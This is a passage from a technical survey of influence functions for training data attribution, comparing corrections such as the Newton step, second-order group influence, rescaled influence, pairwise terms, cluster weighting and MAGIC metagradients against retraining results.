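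The other case is a group of identical copies of one example, in a two-class model whose loss depends only on the raw score and the label. If the target is the raw score on a test example, then

Newton effect = predicted effect / (1 − k·c·xᵀH⁻¹x)

where k is the number of copies, x is their feature vector and c is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score. All the copies supply curvature in the same direction, so the group has only one share, k·c·xᵀH⁻¹x. The predicted effect always has the same sign as the Newton effect, and is too small by a factor between 1 and 1 + σ/λ. The ten B examples are a group of this kind, with a share of 10 × 1 × 1/11.

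These bounds are loose in practice. Koh and colleagues used penalties that were small compared with σ, so the permitted range for self-loss was very wide, but the measured effects fell close to a curve well within it.

### What regularization does

A stronger penalty makes influence estimates more accurate because it lowers every group's curvature share. In the ridge example, raising λ from 1 to 10 cuts the share of the ten B examples from 10/11 to 10/20 and reduces the factor from 11 to 2. With λ = 90, the factor is 1.1.

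A stronger penalty makes the estimate more accurate, but it also shrinks B's weight before the removal, from 0.909 with the weakest penalty to 0.5 with λ = 10 and 0.1 with λ = 90. In that last case, influence predicts the effect of the removal well largely because the model has learned little from those examples.

Rubinstein and Hopkins also found that influence estimates were accurate only under strong regularization on the dataset of dog and fish images, which has more features than training examples. The Newton step was accurate at every regularization strength they tested. A developer who sets the penalty by cross-validation, as Koh and colleagues did, has no reason to expect it to be strong enough for accurate influence estimates.

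### When the sign or the order is wrong

No bound of this kind applies when a group contains different examples and the target is the raw score on a test example. The predicted effect is then a sum of contributions from several directions, some positive and some negative. Each contribution must be multiplied by its own factor of 1/(1 − s), and a large factor on a small contribution can change the ranking of the groups or the sign of the total.

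Koh and colleagues built an artificial dataset for each failure. To produce an estimate with the wrong sign, they drew 60 training examples from each of two overlapping Gaussian clouds in 60 dimensions and set a very weak penalty of 0.001. From all pairs of these examples, they kept the 120 pairs for which influence and the Newton step moved the parameters in the most different directions. They then solved for a test example on which the two estimates would be almost uncorrelated. For some pairs, the estimates had opposite signs. The researchers chose both the pairs and the test example to make the estimates disagree, so the result doesn't show how common such cases are. It does show that the signs can differ even when a group contains only two of the 120 training examples.

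To make influence rank groups differently from the Newton step, they used a dataset with many copies of four distinct points, one from each class on each of two perpendicular axes. They set the points' distances from the origin so that removing copies increased the factor 1/(1 − s) quickly along one axis and slowly along the other. When influence was plotted against the Newton step, the groups fell on two separate lines, and a group with low influence could have a large Newton effect.

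Both demonstrations compare influence with the Newton step, not with retraining. If we add a third feature, C, to the ridge example, the same failures appear when we compare influence with the actual effects of retraining. We add 1,000 examples that have only C, with value 1. Half have label 2 and half have label 0. The target is the raw score on a test example that has both B and C, so it equals the sum of their weights.

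| Group removed | Predicted effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with B | −0.083 | −0.909 |
| 100 with C and label 2 | −0.100 | −0.111 |
| 10 with B and 100 with C and label 0 | +0.017 | −0.798 |

Influence estimates predict a larger effect from removing the 100 C examples with label 2 than from removing the ten B examples, although removing the B examples actually has eight times the effect. For the mixed group, they predict a small rise in the score, because the predicted rise from removing the C examples is slightly larger than the predicted fall from removing the B examples. The score instead falls sharply, because only the B examples account for a large share of the curvature in their direction.

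Influence may have ranked the 1,700 groups per dataset so well because, as Rubinstein and Hopkins suggest, most examples in those datasets have similar leverage. If the estimated effect of every example is too small by about the same factor, the sums for different groups are too small by that factor too, and the groups stay in the same order. This explains both the high correlations and the underestimation, since the factor is never below 1. The explanation is less convincing for groups whose members share much of their curvature. Each of the ten B examples has a leverage of only 1/11, which would suggest a factor of 1.1 for the group, but the actual factor is 11.

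Rubinstein and Hopkins also found a real dataset on which the ranking fails. It consists of 9,600 images of cats and dogs, each described by 2,048 features from a pretrained network, and the model is again a logistic regression. They chose groups of at most 5% of the training data in several ways, including at random, by a shared feature and by similarity. The relation between predicted and actual effects on test predictions differed so much between these methods that a group with a larger predicted effect could have a smaller actual one.

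## The case for correcting the estimate with higher-order terms

The Newton step corrects much of the error in an influence estimate, but it needs a new matrix inverse for every group. Several researchers have proposed corrections that should take less computation, based on different ideas of where the error comes from. Some correct the predicted change in the parameters, others correct the target's response to that change, and one method splits the group into clusters and gives each cluster its own weight.

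### A second term for the parameter change

Suppose again that a group gradually loses weight as t runs from 0 to 1. If every loss is quadratic, the parameters have moved by t(H − tG)⁻¹g at time t, where H is the total curvature, G is the group's part of it and g is the sum of the group's gradients. This can be written as a series in powers of t:

t·H⁻¹g + t²·H⁻¹GH⁻¹g + t³·H⁻¹GH⁻¹GH⁻¹g + …

The influence estimate is the first term at t = 1. The second term adds interactions between group members, because the curvature G and the gradient g are both sums over the group, and multiplying them pairs each example's curvature with every other example's gradient. In a direction where the group's share of the curvature is s, the full series equals the influence estimate times 1 + s + s² + …, which sums to the Newton step's factor of 1/(1 − s).

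Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, stop after two terms, but they expand along a slightly different path. As the group loses weight, they give the remaining examples more, so that the total stays fixed. If the group makes up a fraction p of the training examples, their estimate of the parameter change is

[(1 − 2p)·H⁻¹g + H⁻¹GH⁻¹g] / (1 − p)²

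In a direction with share s, this rebalancing multiplies the influence estimate by (1 − 2p + s)/(1 − p)². When s equals p, this factor simplifies to 1/(1 − p), the same as the Newton step's. The rebalancing therefore suits random groups. A random half of a large dataset has about half the curvature in every direction, and the formula gives the right factor of 2, while the first two terms of the plain series give 1.5.

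A coherent group can supply a share of the curvature in its direction that is far larger than its fraction of the data, and then the rebalancing hardly helps. The ten B examples in the ridge regression are 1% of the data but supply 10/11 of the curvature in their direction. The formula multiplies the influence estimate by 1.93 when the correct factor is 11, so it predicts a change of −0.16 in B's weight instead of −0.91.

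The formula also leaves out the third derivatives of the loss. These are zero for least squares, and Basu and colleagues judge from their experiments that these derivatives are small enough to ignore in classification. They compute H⁻¹g with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that never forms the inverse, and estimate that the extra work is one more product with a Hessian. But H⁻¹g differs for each group, so each group needs its own solve.

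The main tests used logistic regression on a synthetic dataset of 10,000 points and on MNIST, with groups of 1.6% to 60% of the training data removed. The quantity estimated was usually the loss on a test example that the model misclassified. The measure of accuracy was the Pearson correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining.

- For random groups on MNIST, the second term raised the correlation by more than 55% when half the data was removed, and almost always by more than 40% when the group exceeded 36% of the data.
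- For groups drawn from a single class, the gain was at least 15% at every size, including small ones.
- For small random groups, the second term made little difference.

Multiplying every prediction by the same number leaves a Pearson correlation unchanged. The factors that depend on p are the same for all groups of the same size, so the gain among those groups must come from the pairwise term. This is good evidence that interactions matter in linear models.

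The method did poorly on a neural network. Basu and colleagues trained a small network with two hidden layers on MNIST and added damping of 0.01 to the Hessian. Both the first-order and second-order estimates were too small, and neither correlated significantly with the results of retraining, for random or single-class groups. The second-order term improved the correlation only marginally.

They also used their formula to search for the most influential group of a given size. With additive scores, this only requires picking the examples with the highest individual scores. With pairwise terms, it becomes a quadratic optimization problem, which they solved approximately on a synthetic dataset of 20,000 points. The groups they found had more influence than groups chosen by individual scores, especially at large sizes. But they measured that influence with the second-order formula itself, so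 the comparison shows that the search works, but not whether retraining would show the same advantage.

### Taking the series further

The natural next step is to add higher-order terms, as Giordano, Jordan and Broderick did in 2019 in *A Higher-Order Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*. Basu and colleagues describe this as a method for approximating cross-validation, and say its terms differ slightly from theirs because it does not rebalance the weights of the remaining examples.

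The number of terms needed depends on the group's curvature share. For quadratic losses and a share of 0.1, two terms give 99% of the Newton step. For the ten B examples, whose share is 10/11, coming within 10% of the Newton step takes 25 terms. A few extra terms are enough for groups that supply a modest part of the curvature in every direction. For a group that supplies nearly all of the curvature in some direction, solving for the Newton step directly is probably a better use of computation.

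### Rescaling each example's influence

Rubinstein and Hopkins keep the sum over members and change what goes into it. Their rescaled influence function replaces each example's influence with the Newton step for removing that example alone, and then adds up the results:

Σᵢ (H − Gᵢ)⁻¹ gᵢ

Here Gᵢ and gᵢ are the curvature and gradient of the i-th member. In a logistic regression, this means dividing each example's influence by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ is its leverage. The leverages can be computed from the inverse that the influence estimate already uses, and doing so added negligible running time in Rubinstein and Hopkins's experiments. The shortcut extends to any model in which each example adds curvature in only a few directions. Because a group's score is still the sum of its members' rescaled scores, finding the most influential group is as easy as before.

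They designed the method for models with about as many parameters as training examples, or more. In such models a single example can have a high leverage, so its own influence estimate is already too small before anything is added up. They tested logistic regression on five datasets:

- photographs of dogs and fish;
- photographs of cats and dogs;
- photographs of trucks and cars;
- spam and ordinary emails;
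- ESC-50, a collection of sound recordings that the model had to sort into artificial and natural sounds.

None had more than five training examples per feature. The groups ranged from 0.1% to 5% of the training data and included random sets and clusters of similar examples.

In nearly every case, the rescaled estimates were close to both the Newton step and the results of refitting, while the ordinary estimates were usually too small. This held for predicted probabilities, test losses and self-loss. Rescaling also corrected the order in which ordinary influence had ranked groups of cat and dog images. The rescaled estimates were noticeably inaccurate on ESC-50 and some of the smaller samples of film reviews.

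The rescaled estimate was far more accurate than the ordinary one, even though both add up individual terms. Most of the error on these datasets must therefore have come from the terms themselves, which weakens the argument that adding them causes the error.

The theory behind the method explains when this should happen. Rubinstein and Hopkins bound the difference between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step under the condition

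k ≤ 1/(2δC)

where k is the number of examples removed, C is at least as large as every example's rescaling factor 1/(1 − hᵢ), and δ is the largest overlap between the curvatures of any two examples. The bound grows with k² and shrinks as the examples overlap less. For least squares on n random Gaussian points with d features, they estimate that it covers groups of up to about n/√d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. The earlier bound by Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues for ordinary influence reaches only about n/d² in the same setting.

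Random points in many dimensions overlap very little, but members of a coherent group may overlap a lot. In the ridge example, δ is 1/11 and C is 1.1, so the condition allows at most five removals. When five B examples are removed, the rescaled estimate of the change in weight is −0.045, and the actual change is −0.076. When all ten are removed, the rescaled estimate equals the sum of the exact leave-one-out effects, which is a tenth of the actual change.

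The same limit applies to finding poisoned training data, one of the uses Rubinstein and Hopkins propose. They added a mislabelled test image of a car or truck to the training set, predicted how removing it would change the model's score for that same image, and repeated this for many images. Ordinary influence tended to underestimate the change, so a check based on it might miss the poisoned example. The rescaled estimates were much closer. But only one example is removed each time, so the experiment does not test the sum of estimates for a group. If an attacker added k identical copies, each copy's leverage would be at most 1/k, and rescaling would raise its estimated influence by a factor of at most k/(k − 1), which is 1.11 for ten copies. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect the method to be a secure general defence.

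### A pairwise term for the target

Heo and colleagues keep the influence estimate of the parameter change, which is linear, and correct the linear approximation of how the target responds to that change. Their derivation has three steps.

1. Write the predicted parameter change as a sum over the group, u = Σᵢ uᵢ, where uᵢ = H⁻¹gᵢ is the change from removing the i-th member.
2. Approximate the target f by a quadratic instead of a straight line, which gives ∇fᵀu + ½uᵀ(∇²f)u.
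3. Substitute the sum into the second part, so that it becomes a sum over pairs:

½ Σᵢ Σⱼ uᵢᵀ(∇²f)uⱼ

The result is the ordinary influence estimate plus one term for each pair of members. (The double sum also pairs each example with itself, so the correction is not zero even for a single example.)

If the target is a convex loss, a pair's term is positive when removing either example would move the parameters in a similar direction, as measured by the target's curvature. For logistic regression, Heo and colleagues show that the term equals

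(pᵢ − yᵢ)(pⱼ − yⱼ) × similarity of xᵢ and xⱼ

where p is the predicted probability and y is the label, 0 or 1. The residual p − y is negative for every example labelled 1 and positive for every example labelled 0. Two similar examples with the same label therefore have a positive term, and two similar examples with different labels have a negative one. They derive a matching result for neural networks and find the same pattern in image classifiers, where the pairs of classes with the lowest average terms contained images that look alike but have different labels.

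A positive pairwise term always raises the predicted loss. If a group consists of near-copies that keep a test loss low, the ordinary estimate of the effect of removing them grows in proportion to their number, while the pairwise term grows with the square of that number, so the corrected estimate predicts a larger rise. If the near-copies instead harm the model, the ordinary estimate predicts a large benefit from removing them, and the correction reduces it. When examples are added, the ordinary term changes sign but the pairwise term does not, so the correction penalizes redundant data.

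The correction is limited by the accuracy of the predicted parameter change it uses. When the ten B examples are removed and the target is the loss on a test example with feature B, the pairwise term raises the prediction only from 0.0075 to 0.0109, far below the actual 0.4959. The predicted parameter change is eleven times too small, so the pairwise term, which depends on the square of that change, is 121 times too small. For a target that is linear in the parameters, such as a linear model's raw score, the correction is zero.

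Correcting only the error from the shape of the target could increase the total error when a removal lowers a test loss. In that case, the error from the target's shape usually has the opposite sign to the error from lost curvature and partly cancels it.

### Retraining without similar examples

The experiments in Heo and colleagues' paper are a harder test than random subsets, and they include neural networks. There were six combinations of dataset and model:

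- logistic regression on MNIST;
- a small network with two hidden layers on each of MNIST, FashionMNIST, Concrete and Parkinsons (the last two are regression datasets);
- ResNet-9, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10.

For each combination they built 50 groups of 400 training examples. Each group contained one example picked at random and the 399 others for which the model's output was most similar. On Concrete, which is small, each group had 100 examples. They then retrained the model from scratch without each group and measured the change in average test loss.

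Ordinary influence rankings correlated strongly with those from retraining on MNIST, but hardly at all on the hardest combinations. Adding the pairwise term gave the highest correlation in all six combinations and raised Spearman correlation by up to 0.67. TRAK and TracIn, which compares gradients at checkpoints saved during training, did about as well as ordinary influence. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the pairwise term's advantage also held when Heo and colleagues varied the damping twentyfold.

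The gains are more convincing because all groups for a given model had the same size, so a method could not score well just by telling large groups from small ones, as it could in part of Koh and colleagues' study. But the test was limited to small groups, with less than 1% of the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. The members of each group also resembled one another in the model's output, which is a weaker kind of coherence than a shared topic or source, because a classifier can give nearly the same probabilities to pictures that have little else in common. Finally, rank correlation does not measure whether the corrected magnitudes were right.

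Heo and colleagues tried Basu and colleagues' second-order term on the same groups. They found that it gave unstable results when added to ordinary influence, and that it either made no real difference or substantially worsened the correlation when added to their own estimate. They attribute this to the shape of the training loss. A neural network's parameters need not move smoothly as a group loses weight, so a second derivative along that path can be unreliable. But the test loss is a smooth function of the parameters, so its second derivative is safer to use. Basu and colleagues' own result for neural networks fits this explanation.

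In principle, the estimate should include both corrections, because the parameter change and the target each have their own error. If correcting the parameter change makes the prediction worse, the problem may be the curvature used to compute that correction. Heo and colleagues acknowledge that any error in the approximate Hessian carries over to their estimator.

### Choosing instruction data for Llama

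The pairwise term has also been useful for choosing which examples to add when fine-tuning a large language model. Heo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, on examples from a pool of about 270,000 instructions with answers. For each of seven tasks, they selected 13,534 examples, or 5% of the pool.

1. Fine-tune the model on a small random sample, and compute each candidate's gradient in a compressed form.
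2. Score each candidate by its ordinary influence on the task, minus a penalty for its overlap with the examples already chosen.
3. Add the best candidate, update the penalties, and repeat until the set is full.
4. Fine-tune the original model on the selected examples and test it on the task.

The table gives test scores averaged over five random seeds. The last column gives the best result among three other methods: LESS, which compares the directions of gradients, and RDS+ and NV-Embed, which find text that resembles the task.

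| Task | Random choice | Ordinary influence | With pairwise term | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 46.75 | 19.35 | 52.69 | 58.44 (RDS+) |
| AQuA (algebra) | 24.65 | 20.63 | 30.94 | 24.65 (RDS+) |
| ARC-Easy (science) | 90.03 | 88.72 | 90.44 | 90.11 (LESS) |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 56.46 | 48.66 | 63.43 | 62.11 (LESS) |
| PIQA (common sense) | 77.50 | 77.38 | 79.39 | 77.40 (LESS) |
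| ECQA (common sense) | 69.85 | 69.52 | 71.17 | 71.75 (NV-Embed) |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.76 | 76.92 | 79.87 | 76.73 (LESS) |

Ordinary influence did worse than random choice on six of the seven tasks. It averaged 57.3, compared with 63.0 for random choice and 66.9 for influence with the pairwise term. Both versions of influence used the same gradients, so the difference between them comes from the pairwise term's penalty for overlap. Adding the term took only about 50 seconds per task on top of 31 GPU-hours.

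A smaller experiment by Heo and colleagues suggests why ordinary influence does so badly. When they used it to select small training sets for MNIST and FashionMNIST, nearly all the selected examples came from a few classes, because the examples with the highest scores tend to resemble one another. When they added the pairwise term, the selection was about as varied as a random sample.

This is strong evidence against choosing data by adding up individual scores. It is weaker evidence that the corrected estimate is accurate, because a rough penalty for redundancy might produce much of the same gain. Heo and colleagues did not compare predicted with measured effects in this experiment.

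### Separate weights for different parts of a group

An influence estimate for a group can be close to zero because none of its members matters much, or because large effects in opposite directions cancel. Choi and colleagues try to recover the information lost when the members' effects are summed. They show that the ordinary estimate can be seen as the average of one point per member, where each point is that member's predicted parameter change multiplied by the size of the group. They measure how widely these points spread around the average and call this measure "Bregman information". For a particular target, it is half the variance of the members' influence scores.

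In random groups of 1% of the training data, a larger spread was correlated with a larger squared error. The median Spearman correlation was 0.87 for logistic regression on the dog and fish images, 0.70 for a small network on MNIST and 0.53 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. At 50% of the data, all three correlations were below 0.15. The spread might therefore help identify errors for small groups, but it is of little use for large ones.

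Their correction splits the group and weights each part separately.

1. Divide the group into a few clusters of examples with similar gradients.
2. Compute the ordinary influence estimate of the parameter change for each cluster. Call these changes Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on. With weights of 1 they add up to the ordinary estimate.
3. Choose new weights α₁, α₂ and so on, so that the combined change minimises a quadratic approximation of the loss that leaves out the removed group's curvature.

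The last step means solving one small equation for each cluster r:

Σₛ αₛ·Δᵣᵀ(H − G)Δₛ = Δᵣᵀg

The Newton step inverts the matrix H − G. This method solves only for a few weights, so its result is a Newton step restricted to combinations of the clusters' directions. With a single cluster, it can only lengthen or shorten the ordinary estimate.

Using more than one cluster can help with a mixed group, such as the 10 B examples and 100 C examples in the ridge example. The B and C gradients are perpendicular, so clustering separates them. The table compares each method's prediction of the raw score, with damping equal to the penalty.

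| Estimate | Predicted change in score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | +0.017 |
| Second-order group influence | −0.056 |
| Rescaled influence | +0.009 |
| Pairwise term for the target | +0.017 |
| One cluster | +0.019 |
| Two clusters | −0.798 |
| Actual effect | −0.798 |

With two clusters, the method can multiply the B examples' contribution by 11 and the C examples' by 1.11. A single weight has to fall between these values, and it is close to 1.11 because the C examples dominate the group's gradient. The example is unusually favourable to the method because each cluster lies entirely in one direction, whereas in real data curvature shares also vary within a cluster.

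Choi and colleagues measured accuracy by R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared prediction errors to the variation in the measured effects. They did not rescale the predictions first, so a method that ranks groups perfectly but gets the magnitudes wrong scores low. The table gives medians over about 100 test examples, each with 100 groups.

| Model and share of data removed | Ordinary influence | One cluster | Two clusters | Unrestricted correction |
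|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, dogs and fish, 30% | 0.862 | 0.891 | 0.945 | 0.990 |
| Small network, MNIST, 10% | 0.978 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10, 1% | 0.891 | 0.965 | 0.975 | not reported |

For the two neural networks, a single weight accounted for most of the gain, so the ordinary estimate was wrong mainly in magnitude. Splitting the group mattered more on the dog and fish images, which have more features than training examples, and using ten clusters raised R² to 0.983. The rankings hardly changed in any of the three settings because ordinary influence already had Spearman correlations of at least 0.98.

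The unrestricted correction, which solves for the whole parameter change, was more accurate than two clusters in both settings where Choi and colleagues report it, so the argument for clustering has to be that it takes less computation. They found that grouping examples by plain distance between gradients cut the median clustering time on MNIST from 59 seconds to 0.3 without loss of accuracy. A further shortcut leaves out how removing one cluster changes the curvature along another's direction. It roughly halved the time for that stage, but when 30% of MNIST was removed it did slightly worse than a single weight (0.962 against 0.964). These timings cover separate stages, so they do not show whether the whole method is faster than the unrestricted correction.

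Two choices probably make these scores higher than they would be in practice. Choi and colleagues drew every group at random, so the groups should have had similar curvature shares in most directions, which is the easiest case for any estimate. They also compared the predictions with the PBRF, the local adjustment of the trained model that a damped influence estimate approximates, rather than with retrained models. The R² of 0.975 for ResNet-9 therefore shows that the method predicts this adjustment well, but the adjustment could still differ from a model trained without the group.

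In these four papers, only Heo and colleagues both retrained neural networks without groups of similar examples and found a clear gain from a correction. The largest network in those experiments was ResNet-9. In their experiments with Llama, they added data instead of removing it. None of the four papers removed a coherent group, such as all the text on one topic, from a language model's training data and retrained the model to check the prediction.

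## The case that the derivative itself is wrong in neural networks

The corrections in the previous section change how an influence estimate extrapolates, but they all start from the gradients and the Hessian at the trained parameters. These give the true derivative only if training ended at a minimum of its objective and retraining would end at the same minimum, slightly shifted. Neural networks usually meet neither condition, so the estimated derivative can itself be wrong. If so, the estimates should be inaccurate even when only one example is removed, where extrapolation hardly matters.

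### Poor predictions for single examples

Koh and Liang showed in 2017 that influence estimates worked for one small convolutional network with 2,600 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested how far this result extends. They removed single training examples, retrained, and compared the predicted and actual effects on the loss for one test example at a time.

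On Iris, a tiny dataset of flower measurements, the network was small enough that its exact Hessian could be inverted, so errors could not come from approximating it. The Spearman correlation was 0.97 when the training objective included a penalty on large parameters and 0.51 without it. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

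The table gives Spearman correlations for larger networks, all trained with the penalty. Each value covers the 40 training examples with the highest influence on one test example, either the one with the highest loss or the one with the median loss.

| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | not tested | not tested |
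| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

The penalty did not help in every case. For the CIFAR-10 test example with the highest loss, VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations without it. For a ResNet-50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images.

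Basu and colleagues attributed much of this to the first-order approximation, which they expected to be less accurate in deeper networks because those had larger curvatures. They measured the actual effect of removing an example by continuing to train the finished model without it, on ImageNet for about 5% of the original training time. When they continued for the same time with no image removed, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Changes of that size can easily hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million, so the ImageNet result is weak evidence against the estimates. Basu and colleagues suggested removing groups to get a more reliable measurement. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) later revisited these experiments and examined the metrics and procedures used for validation.

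### Five sources of the mismatch

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts.

1. **Warm-start gap.** The formula describes a small move away from the trained parameters, whereas retraining starts again from the initial ones. If the objective has many minima, the two can end in different places.
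2. **Proximity gap.** Damping has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters. Retraining has no such penalty.
3. **Non-convergence gap.** If training stopped early, further training would move the parameters even with no example removed. The formula leaves this movement out.
4. **Linearization error.** The straight line departs from the curve it approximates. This part includes the lost curvature described earlier.
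5. **Solver error.** In a large model, iterative methods only approximate the product of the inverse Hessian and a gradient.

To measure the parts, Bae and colleagues trained a series of models that introduced these differences one at a time, and recorded how much the outputs on the training data changed at each stage. They repeated this for 20 randomly chosen examples per model. All five parts were small for logistic regression. For the neural networks, which ranged from small image classifiers to a two-layer transformer, the first three parts were much larger than the last two, usually by at least a factor of ten. The non-convergence gap was the largest part for the transformer, which they had trained for only 10 epochs (passes through the data) because it overfitted after that.

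These results suggest that curvature is not the reason for poor leave-one-out predictions. When one example is removed, the linear approximation is accurate, but it approximates something other than retraining. But when Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the data from a small MNIST network, the linearization error and the warm-start gap both rose sharply. More damping reduced the linearization and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so tuning the damping cannot remove the mismatch with retraining.

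### What the usual estimates approximate

The quantity that influence estimates do approximate is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped. For a removed group, the PBRF is the parameter vector θ that minimises

Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − Σⱼ ℓⱼ(θ) + (γ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first sum covers all the training examples. Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the network's output on an example has moved from its old value. For squared error, it is half the squared distance between the old and new outputs. The second sum covers the removed examples and pushes their loss up. The last term, with damping γ, keeps the parameters near θˢ.

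If nothing is removed, θˢ minimises this objective even if training stopped early, because every term is zero at θˢ. The PBRF therefore separates the response to the removal from the effect of training for longer. The table gives the Spearman correlations, across single removals, of influence estimates on MNIST with the PBRF and with two kinds of retraining.

| Network | Retraining from the initial parameters | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
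|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals per network, a correlation between about -0.45 and 0.45 could be due to chance. Every value in the first column falls within that range, and every value in the last column is above it.

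Bae and colleagues conclude that influence estimates accurately approximate a different quantity, the PBRF, which serves many of the same purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That is a reasonable defence if the aim is to find which examples support a model's present behaviour. The PBRF is less useful for predicting what a model would be like if it were trained without a body of text, because it keeps the network's outputs near their old values and so cannot show what the network would have learned instead.

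### When noise hides the effect

Leave-one-out tests can also fail when the estimate is good, because two training runs on the same data usually give different models. At the noise level that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, even a perfect predictor of the average outcome would have a correlation of only about 0.48 with the results of one training run per subset. Removing a single example changes the model far less than redrawing the whole subset, so a perfect predictor's correlation in leave-one-out tests should be much lower.

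*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats each training run as a sample from a distribution of possible models. On this view, leave-one-out tests are "not broken, just noisy", and an estimate should predict how the distribution changes when data are removed. The paper defines an example's distributional influence as the difference between the target's distributions with and without that example in the training data. This difference can be measured as a shift in the mean, a change in the variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The usual LDS tests only the mean because it averages over runs.

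In a small regression problem, removing one point shifted the average prediction the most, while removing another barely shifted it but made the predictions vary much more between runs. On MNIST, Mlodozeniec and colleagues used influence estimates to find images whose removal would reduce this variance, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

They also prove a result that limits the claim that the derivative is wrong. Under certain conditions, the derivative converges during training to the ordinary formula, apart from a component in directions where the loss is flat. To see why, let r be the derivative of the parameters as an example loses weight, followed through training step by step. Each update multiplies r by (I − ηH), where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate and H is the Hessian of the current batch. If the example is in the batch, the update also adds ηg, where g is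 the example's gradient. Late in training, these two changes balance on average when r = H⁻¹g, which is the ordinary formula.

The theorem allows a non-convex loss, but it requires the learning rate to shrink at a suitable rate and training to settle at a local minimum. It also assumes an exact Hessian without damping, which is infeasible for a large model. On a small regression dataset, the correlation between the two derivatives reached about 0.9 late in training and was higher with smaller learning rates. The formula is therefore better suited to long training with small steps than to short runs with large ones.

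The other way to deal with noise is to remove it. For any prediction, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error into

(prediction − average outcome)² + variance between runs

Their tests fix all the randomness in training, which makes the second term zero. Any error that remains must come from the estimate.

### Computing the derivative through training

MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, April 2025) computes the derivative of the actual training run. Each training update takes the current state (the parameters and any running averages the optimizer keeps), computes the gradients on a batch, and produces the next state. An example's weight multiplies its gradient in every batch that contains it. MAGIC starts at the last update and works backward.

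1. Train the model once with all randomness fixed.
2. Compute the gradient of the target, such as the loss on one test example, with respect to the final state.
3. Reload the state and batch from just before the last update. Compute how much the target would change if each example in that batch had slightly more weight in this update alone, and record the results.
4. Use the chain rule to convert the gradient from step 2 into a gradient with respect to this earlier state.
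5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every earlier update, back to the start of training.
6. Add up the recorded contributions for each example. These sums form the metagradient, with one number per training example.

To predict the effect of removing a group, one adds its members' numbers and reverses the sign. This estimate is still first-order and additive, but it needs no inverse Hessian or damping and does not assume that training reached a minimum.

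The ten B examples from the ridge regression show the difference. The A examples do not affect B's weight, so we can leave them out. Gradient descent from a weight of 0 with a learning rate of 0.01 gives a weight of 0.268 after three steps. If the target is the weight itself, the backward pass gives each example a contribution of 0.0081 through the last update, 0.0080 through the second and 0.0079 through the first, or 0.0240 in total. The predicted effect of removing one example is therefore −0.0240, and retraining for three steps without it changes the weight by −0.0243. The ordinary formula gives −0.0665 because it divides the example's remaining gradient by the curvature, as if training had continued until the weight settled.

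The next table shows the change in weight when all ten examples are removed, after different amounts of training.

| Training steps | Ordinary formula | Metagradient | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −0.665 | −0.240 | −0.268 |
| 10 | −0.340 | −0.375 | −0.626 |
| 100 | −0.083 | −0.083 | −0.909 |

After three training steps, a linear approximation is nearly right, and the ordinary influence formula fails because its slope is wrong. After 100 steps, the formula's slope agrees with the metagradient's, but both predictions are eleven times too small because the effect of removing the examples is no longer close to linear. A metagradient corrects the slope but not the error from the linear approximation.

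### How much of the error is in the slope

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC in three settings:

- a ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10;
- GPT-2, with 125 million parameters, fine-tuned on 4,608 passages from Wikipedia;
- Gemma-2B, an open language model from Google, fine-tuned on about 300,000 instructions with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the parameters.

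MAGIC was tested by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining, and computing the LDS for the loss on individual test examples. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, and the next-best method scored 0.25. On Gemma-2B, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions also matched the measured losses in absolute size.

All three methods extrapolate along a straight line, so curvature cannot explain the gap between them. At 1% removal, a line with the correct slope predicts retraining almost perfectly, so most of the error in the other methods must come from their slopes. This is the best evidence for the third view, that the derivative itself is wrong, and it includes results from language models.

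The comparison puts TRAK at some disadvantage, because TRAK is meant to predict average behaviour and some of the change in a single run may be peculiar to that run. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that predicting a single model is harder. They argue that averaging accurate single-model predictions over many seeds would also predict the average accurately, but they test only single models. A developer who deletes data and retrains with a new seed should expect a match well below 0.96.

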